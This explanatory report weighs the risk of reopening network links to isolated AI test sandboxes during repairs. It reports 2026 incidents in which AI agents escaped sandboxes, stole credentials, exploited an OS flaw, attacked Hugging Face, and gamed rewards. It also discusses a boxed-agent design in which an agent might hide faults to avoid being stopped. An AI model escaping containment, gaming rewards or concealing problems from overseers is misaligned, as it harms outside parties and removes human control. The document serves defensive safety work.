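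Other shares vary with what people count. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' bulletin *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) reports that only three of 38 major incidents (8%) happened while staff were starting up continuous equipment. Those three killed 22 people, though, so start-ups might matter more if we measure harm instead of counting incidents.

*The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) cites an analysis of large insured losses in which failures of operation were the main cause of 57% of the losses. Over 90% of those failures happened during transient or maintenance work, which amounts to just over half of all the losses. Again, no hours are given for that work, so the share can't be converted into a rate.

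One of Clarke's cases would be hard to classify in any such count. In 2013, staff at a Louisiana plant put a spare heat exchanger back into service after 16 months of isolation. During those months, propane had got in through a valve that had leaked or been opened by mistake. The exchanger exploded about three minutes after hot water began flowing through it, killing two people. If a failure is dated by when the crossing happened, isolation failed during normal running, and the reconnection did the damage. Accident statistics would probably list the explosion under transient operations.

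### Changes that cause outages

Software companies have similar figures for outages caused by changes. Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, its method of running large services, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* gives firmer evidence for a similar figure, from a sample of thousands of outage reports from 2010 to 2017. New software triggered 37% of those outages and new settings triggered 31%.

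These figures are shares of failures, not failure rates. Google could hardly stay online if 70% of its changes caused failures. Even specialists can confuse the two, however. *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes* (Kapel, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) cites the 70% figure and adds that it is often called the "change failure rate", which the paper defines as the percentage of deployments that cause a failure.

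A company's changes can cause most of its outages even if about 98% of those changes are harmless. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) examined about 175,000 changes made over a year at the bank ING and linked 2.4% of them to a serious incident. IBM found problems with 2.1% of 227,700 changes, including changes that failed to deploy.

Even these rates depend on how well people keep records. The earlier ING study found that only about 1% of changes caused incidents, but it counted incidents during implementation, and some problems appear hours or days later. The study also notes that staff often don't record which change caused an incident, partly because they are under pressure to resolve it. If the same is true of AI laboratories, the records of emergency openings may be the least complete.

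The figures from Google, ING and IBM combine routine and urgent changes, so they don't show whether urgency adds risk. Most of these changes were also meant to last, unlike a temporary reconnection.

### Fixes that add new faults

Research on faulty bug fixes is more relevant to the firmware that the laboratory's engineer installed at midnight. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled post-release fixes to four large operating systems and found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% were wrong and affected users. This rate is per fix and covers all such fixes, not just urgent ones.

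Yin and colleagues also found that developers who had never worked on the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. This share supports the argument about visiting technicians only if those developers made a smaller share of the correct fixes. If they also made 27% of the correct fixes, their fixes failed at the same rate as everyone else's.

Castelluccio, An and Khomh (2017), in *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?*, studied patches that Mozilla moved early into more stable versions of its Firefox browser, cutting at least six weeks of testing. Between 7.9% and 8.8% of these patches introduced new faults, depending on the version. That rate seems lower than the rate for the operating system fixes, but it doesn't show that rushing improves software, because the programs and methods were different and Mozilla's release managers had already rejected some of the riskier patches. A fair test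 would compare Mozilla's rushed patches with its unhurried ones.

Faulty patches in the public release were larger than clean ones, with a median of 108 lines compared with 27. If this pattern carries over to reconnections, how much crosses the boundary may matter more than how quickly someone approves it.

There is some evidence that people check urgent work less. *Hot Fixing in the Wild* (Hanna, Zamorano López and colleagues, 2026) used three small language models to identify urgent fixes in public software projects. Depending on the model, 30% to 50% of these fixes included changes to tests, compared with about 54% of ordinary fixes. Developers also accepted 59% to 70% of the urgent fixes, compared with about 45% of ordinary ones.

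Hanna and colleagues counted a fix as urgent only if somebody proposed it within 12 hours of the problem report and closed it within another 24. That rule favours small, simple changes, which may need fewer new tests anyway. The study also didn't measure how often the fixes failed, so it supports the idea that people skip checks, but not that skipping them causes breaches.

Other research suggests that urgent fixes can be fairly safe if people keep them narrow. *Hot Fixing Software* (2024), a review, describes a study of user ratings in Google's app store, which concluded that hot fixes did no harm as long as they only fixed bugs. Urgent work also isn't always hurried. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) found that developers gave high priority to changes proposed after an incident, but on average didn't finish them any faster than other changes.

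### Why nobody can do the sum for AI agents

The most obvious obstacle is that there are too few AI incidents. At most one of the five independent cases from 2026 happened during a reconnection, and only if OpenAI's rebuild of its package service counts as a reconnection. If AI laboratories also reconnected for 40 hours a year, the ratio would be about 55 with the rebuild included and zero without it.

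The figure of 40 hours is invented, and no laboratory seems to publish the real one. If reconnections took 400 hours a year, the same single case would give a ratio of only about five.

Hours may also be the wrong unit, because laboratories run many agents at once. Suppose a laboratory normally runs 500 agents but only five while a link is open for repairs. If we count each agent's hours separately, the invented ratio of 93 becomes about 9,300. If the laboratory pauses every agent during repairs, reconnections add no agent-hours, although an outside attacker could still use the link.

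Some developers have published the number of test runs, which is at least a measure of exposure. Anthropic's first search found that six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, involved break-ins at real organisations. At AISI, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. All of those runs took place during normal operation, so we can't use these rates to compare normal operation with reconnections.

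Runs that share a fault aren't independent. Counting the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face as 700 breaches would give a very precise rate for what was one event. The runs that used the open link at Irregular raise the same problem.

Late discovery distorts both the share and the rate. If the invented laboratories have found only half of their breaches from normal running, the true number is 14 instead of seven. The reconnection share then falls from 30% to 18%, and the ratio falls from 93 to 47.

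Automated monitors may be particularly likely to miss failures in AI systems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, not automated monitors, detected 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other services. Those incidents were mostly slow or failing services, which customers notice and complain about, but an agent quietly reaching the internet would not prompt such complaints.

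Finally, companies choose what to disclose. A company might be more willing to publish a breach it can blame on a difficult repair than one caused by months of inattention, or it might keep quiet about an embarrassing override. We don't know which is more common, so we can't correct for the bias.

### A record that would allow an estimate

A laboratory could collect most of the missing information by filling in a short form each time it opens a link, whether or not anything goes wrong. The form for the Friday-night repair might look like this.

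| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing times, planned and actual | Firewall route open from 21:00 to 02:00, with no planned closing time; supplier's account still active on Monday | Hours of exposure for each connection |
| Reason | Failed storage system; emergency | Comparing emergencies with planned work |
| Approver | Duty manager alone, using the break-glass account | Testing whether skipped approvals matter |
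| What crossed, and in which direction | Remote session, firmware, laptop and USB drive in; fault data out | Tracing a breach that someone discovers later |
| Protections switched off | One traffic alarm and a malware scanner | Testing whether one repair disables several controls |
| Agents running | None, because the fault had stopped the test | Exposure per agent |
| Near misses | None seen, but the alarm was off | Estimating risk before there are many breaches |

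The laboratory would also need to record the hours its system ran normally, the number of agents running, and any breaches or near misses in that time. This is a realistic amount of work. The bank ING produces thousands of change tickets a month, which already include a description, an approval, an agreed time window and a result. The tickets also link to some of the incidents that followed.

One laboratory's records wouldn't be enough. A laboratory that reconnects for 40 hours in a year without a breach can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one breach in 13 hours of reconnection. If 100 such laboratories pooled their records and none had a breach, they could lower that limit to about one in 1,300 hours. That is the actual rate in the invented example, so even 100 clean records wouldn't prove that reconnections were safe.

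Laboratories could get an estimate sooner from near misses, which should be more common than breaches. OpenAI recorded three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through its rebuilt package service on 6 July, two days before agents got out. If laboratories logged the state of the link at every such attempt, they could compare reconnections with normal running. But an engineer who silences alarms during a repair also stops them from recording near misses, so a log with few entries might only mean that the alarms were off. For a fair comparison, laboratories would have to count blocked attempts the same way during repairs and normal running, using a log that repair staff cannot switch off.

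## Whether a reconnection can be made safe

Nobody yet knows how often reconnections fail, but we can look at why they do. If the danger comes mostly from silenced alarms, forgotten accounts and skipped checks, a better procedure should remove most of it. If it comes from the open path itself, even careful staff should avoid reconnecting. One way to tell is to imagine the laboratory's Friday-night repair done properly and see what could still go wrong.

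### The Friday-night repair, done properly

The engineer starts by stopping every agent, so that none can use the link while it is open. This can be quick, as in July, when AISI ended all its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It is harder to be sure that nothing is still running. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

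Before changing anything, the engineer copies the logs and disks, because the repair may otherwise destroy the only evidence of whether an agent caused the fault. OpenAI's responders kept files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and stolen credentials in those files helped link the agents to the Hugging Face attack.

The engineer then rebuilds the system from a trusted copy instead of repairing the broken one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) advises operators of essential services to keep tested, known-good copies of firmware, settings and procedures offline. One reason is that an intruder may have acted before the system was isolated, or left behind something that starts working later.

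A full rebuild may be justified even for a failed storage system, because OpenAI's July outage looked like an ordinary fault until staff found the agents' accounts during the recovery. Staff may also need to restore the model from a trusted copy. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards, and restarted from an earlier version.

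Next, the engineer deletes stored material and replaces credentials so that later agents can't use what earlier ones left. This can be a big job. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including keys to the package service and login details for a security tool. Changing only the password on the broken machine would have left nearly all of them working. Agents may also have left material outside the laboratory. AISI had to work with GitHub, the code-sharing site, to remove what its agents had left there.

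The engineer opens the firewall route only at this point. It connects one supplier to one machine and closes automatically at a set time, even if everyone forgets about it. The supplier's account and keys also need to expire, because they can outlast the route. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens for OpenAI's package service that were valid for a year.

Somebody else then checks from outside that only the intended machine can be reached, and from inside that the system can't reach anything else. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends regular tests in both directions, with an alert if isolation has failed. The checks need to cover more than the planned route. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to create new entry points from the internet, which may have exposed part of the company's internal infrastructure.

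The laboratory restarts storage first, then the package proxy, and agents last. Starting with a few agents limits the harm if something is wrong, but a first day without incident is only weak evidence that the reconnection is safe. If one agent in 10,000 would find a remaining flaw, a first group of 100 has only about a 1% chance of revealing it.

Before any agent returns, somebody confirms that the link is closed, the supplier's account and remote-support program are gone, and the alarm and scanner are back on. Nobody did this on the original Friday night, so the laboratory's assurance to its managers on Monday was wrong.

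The times below are invented, but they give an idea of the cost.

| Step | With no preparation | With spares and rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Preserve evidence | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Rebuild from a trusted copy | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| Delete stored material and replace credentials | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| Open the link and make the repair | 5 hours | 2 hours |
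| Check from outside and inside | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Restart services in stages | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Confirm closure and start the first agents | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 78 hours | About 18 hours |

If the engineer starts at nine on Friday evening, the prepared version ends on Saturday afternoon, but the unprepared version ends at three on Tuesday morning, after the test results are due.

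### Two restorations at OpenAI

OpenAI restored its research environment twice in July, each time after agents had taken control of the package service. These two attempts are the closest thing to a test of whether the restoration procedure matters.

| | 5 to 7 July | From 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Hacking tests stopped for about two days | Hacking tests stopped, then all work with the main model family |
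| Rebuilding | The package service | The compromised cluster, its database and its storage |
| Credentials and stored material | Agents' credentials cancelled; shared credential removed from new work | 22 administrator accounts removed; 311 message-board repositories disabled |
| Connections | Package service back within hours, with some requests blocked | All outbound access denied at first; package service later removed |
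| Return of agents | Tens of thousands in parallel | One workload at a time, subject to review |

The first restoration covered about half of the laboratory's procedure. But it brought back the same kind of service, and the agents returned to it in huge numbers. The second restoration was broader and slower. OpenAI did not automatically let even its lower-risk hacking tests resume.

OpenAI published its account while the work was still under way, so it does not show whether the second restoration has held. Even if no further escapes follow, a large part of the reason may be that OpenAI stopped using the model that had done most of the damage.

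OpenAI's plan to clarify who approves a restoration could matter more than any single technical step, though it doesn't name a person or team. During the laboratory's repair, the engineer and the duty manager both wanted the system back by Monday, so neither was well placed to judge whether it was ready. The laboratory needs to choose in advance someone with no stake in the deadline to make that decision.

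### Checks at Anthropic and the UK institute

After its own incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for human review.

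Anthropic now requires testing partners, by default, to use a sandbox with no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model itself, and partners must verify this before every evaluation. The check would probably have caught the open link at Irregular, since the link was open before the runs began. The check works the same way whether a forgotten repair or an ordinary mistake left a link open, so a laboratory can use it without knowing which is more common.

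The check would not have caught OpenAI's July escape, because the sandbox was set up as intended and the agents used an unknown flaw. For such cases, Anthropic wants partners to ask the model to try to escape before the real test. People supervise the attempt closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally a second sandbox around the first. Partners also have to confirm that each task can be solved, since impossible tasks encourage agents to look elsewhere for a solution.

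Another requirement is that partners tell a model it "should not access the internet", rather than that it has no internet access. If somebody leaves a link open after a repair, the instruction still applies, but the claim that the model has no access becomes false and may lead it to doubt that what it finds is real.

AISI has changed its default, so internet access must now be "actively justified" for each evaluation. It already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, so the July test was something of an exception. The new rule should prevent people from granting access out of habit. But a justification can go out of date, as AISI's earlier judgement about the risk did, so each one should probably have an expiry date.

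Most of these changes are about what may stay connected during ordinary work. They should also make a bad repair less harmful, but they don't include a procedure for opening a link for an hour and then closing it.

### A room where opening the door ends the run

An older proposal is meant to remove the AI's interest in being let out. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that chooses its actions to maximize numerical reward. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1.

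The agent works in sessions, called episodes, with a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all the remaining steps earn zero. At step *j* of an episode with *m* steps, numbered from zero, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

*r*(*j*) + *r*(*j* + 1) + … + *r*(*m* − 1),

where *r* is the reward at each step. The sum leaves out everything after the current episode.

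The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then its rewards for that episode are fixed. It therefore gains nothing from causing events outside and has no reason to fake a fault to get the door open, as Armstrong worried a boxed AI might.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 per step. If a fire alarm makes the operator leave after 60 steps, the agent loses 32 in expected reward. An early opening can never increase its reward, and the run stops automatically, so nobody has to remember to stop it during an emergency.

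The argument assumes that the room doesn't leak information and that nobody tampers with the computer. Repairs make the second assumption hard to meet, since a technician who installs new firmware is changing the computer on purpose. The agent must also believe that outside events can't affect its reward, and it has to learn this from experience.

Even an agent with an accurate picture of the world might wrongly suspect that what counts is the reward number stored in the computer's memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, call memory "a famously mutable substrate". The agent might trick the operator into starting something in the outside world that later changes the number.

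To discourage this belief, the design makes the agent favour explanations of the world that need little memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies an explanation's starting probability by a number *β* between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5, an explanation that needs ten more units starts out about 1,000 times less likely. Cohen and colleagues assume that explanations in which outside events affect the reward need more memory than the true one, because they must represent the outside world as well as the room. Their evidence is preliminary. In ten simulated environments, agents for larger environments tended to use larger networks.

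Given these assumptions, they prove that if the memory penalty is severe enough, the agent almost certainly loses all interest in the outside world eventually. They have only informal arguments about its behaviour before then, but they expect it to learn quite early that an open door means no more reward, especially if people teach it this repeatedly. If they are right, rehearsing early openings would make the agent safer as well as train the staff.

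An agent that loses reward when the door opens has an incentive to keep it closed. In the comments on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Wei Dai imagines an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. The agent would say no even if the true answer were yes, because a yes would make the operator leave. Cohen accepted that the design works only for tasks the operator can reward without leaving the room.

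The laboratory would have the same problem with its failing disk. If the agent lost reward whenever staff stopped the test for a repair, it would have no reason to break the disk but a good reason not to report that the disk was failing. Staff couldn't rely on the agent's reports, but they could monitor the hardware separately.

An emergency also weakens one of the paper's replies. The agent might threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues answer that the operator could prevent the harm by avoiding any action outside that the agent might have influenced. An operator who has just run out to deal with a fire must act, although the threat would still have to be believable.

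The proposed room also puts its operator at risk. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers. If the pressure rises unexpectedly, the system erases the computer's memory and blows everything up. The exit button disarms the explosives before the operator leaves. Cohen and colleagues think the risk to the operator is much smaller than the risk to a coal miner.

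Nobody can build the agent, because it would have to consider too many possible explanations of the world. Real agents also break the design's main rule. OpenAI's agents went onto the internet because an answer found there could raise their score before the run ended. A laboratory can still copy the design's order of events, in which the run ends before anyone opens a connection.

### Emergencies that can't wait

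The most obvious objection to a careful procedure is that people won't have time for it. Even the prepared version of the laboratory's repair takes 18 hours, more than three times as long as OpenAI's first rebuild. If a procedure is too slow, people will use the break-glass account instead.

But an AI laboratory can usually wait to reconnect. A late test result may annoy somebody, whereas a power company has to keep supplying electricity. Cutting a link is also much quicker than restoring it safely, so a laboratory can respond to most dangers by disconnecting immediately and reconnecting later.

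Urgent deployment is harder because delay can hurt people outside the laboratory. If criminals are already attacking the laboratory's customers, it needs to deploy the agent's repair immediately. But the live servers need only the repaired code, so two people could check it and take it to them on a clean drive. This is faster than the full procedure and keeps the sandbox disconnected, though a quick review might still miss something harmful in the code.

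The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises operators of essential services to prepare for isolation in advance. It wants them to be able to run vital systems for three months without outside connections, and to rebuild those systems completely if necessary. This includes identifying the spare equipment they need and keeping it within quick reach. A draft guide for manufacturers from the US standards institute NIST (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026) also recommends planning recovery in advance, because layered defences can't remove every risk.

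A spare storage system might have made the laboratory's Friday-night connection unnecessary. The engineer could have installed it, restored the data from a tested backup, and sent the broken system away for repair the following week. The supplier might not have been available anyway. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its July 2026 guidance that many operators will compete for the same vendors and incident responders in a crisis.

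The guidance also includes a five-step plan for a fictional electricity company to isolate its systems. The company first cuts off remote workers, then remote access from within its own sites, and continues until its vital systems are connected to nothing else. It decides beforehand what will trigger each step. A laboratory could write a similar plan and follow it in reverse to reconnect, with someone's approval at each step.

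Operators should rehearse isolating all their vital systems, because a test of just one may miss something that the others depend on. They should also keep a printed copy of the plan, because engineers couldn't use instructions stored on the system that had just failed.

### The cost of staying closed

A laboratory that rarely reconnects may avoid dangerous openings but fall behind on security patches. The Australian Signals Directorate lists this among the risks of isolation, along with reduced visibility from outside and a greater chance that removable media will bring in malware. These risks can combine, because isolated operators depend more on USB drives, and the machines that scan those drives may also be missing updates.

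Known security flaws matter more when an AI agent is already inside a system. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents noticed that their machine's operating system had a recently published flaw. They found code that exploited it, adapted it, and took full control of the computer running their container. We don't know whether OpenAI could have installed a fix by then.

The laboratory therefore has to balance the risk of each opening against the risk of delaying patches. Suppose each opening has a 0.1% chance of causing a breach, and each month of average delay adds 0.6 percentage points to the yearly risk. If openings are evenly spaced, the average delay is half the time between them.

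| Openings a year | Average delay | Risk from openings | Risk from delay | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 0.1% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 1 month | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 12 | 2 weeks | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 52 | Half a week | 5.2% | 0.07% | 5.3% |

On these invented figures, patching every two months is best, and patching once a year is about three times as risky. If a safer procedure halved the risk of each opening, patching every month and every two months would be equally good, each with a risk of 0.9%. A safer procedure is therefore useful partly because it lets the laboratory reconnect more often.

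A laboratory can schedule patches, unlike emergencies, so most reconnections to install them should be planned. A laboratory that keeps up with patches should also have fewer emergencies caused by old software, although new patches sometimes cause faults.

### Flaws that survive a rebuild

A trusted copy is one that nobody has tampered with, but it can still contain undiscovered flaws. If the flaw that agents used on 8 July was already in the package software, an untampered copy would have had it too. Testing could have found it first, but flaws that rarely lead to an escape take many attempts to find. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the laboratory needs about 30,000 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing an escape. Anthropic recommends lengthy testing for a similar reason, since some evaluations involve thousands of runs.

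More time doesn't guarantee a good review either. In April, well before its incidents came to light, Anthropic paused changes to its training environments for about a month to overhaul them. It found problems in more than 10% of them and allowed those back only once they were fixed. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments stayed in use.

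Most of what went wrong on the laboratory's Friday night came from doing the repair badly. The engineer could have prevented the silent alarm, the forgotten account and the unchecked firmware and still made the repair. But an unknown flaw in the path can let something through even when everyone follows the procedure. Stopping the agents first removes much of that danger during the repair, but the danger returns if the laboratory restores a flawed service and then lets the agents use it.

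OpenAI eventually dealt with this by removing the package service from its research environment. It has also barred high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through other services, except for a cached service that some tasks need. A flaw in that service could still let an agent out during normal operation.
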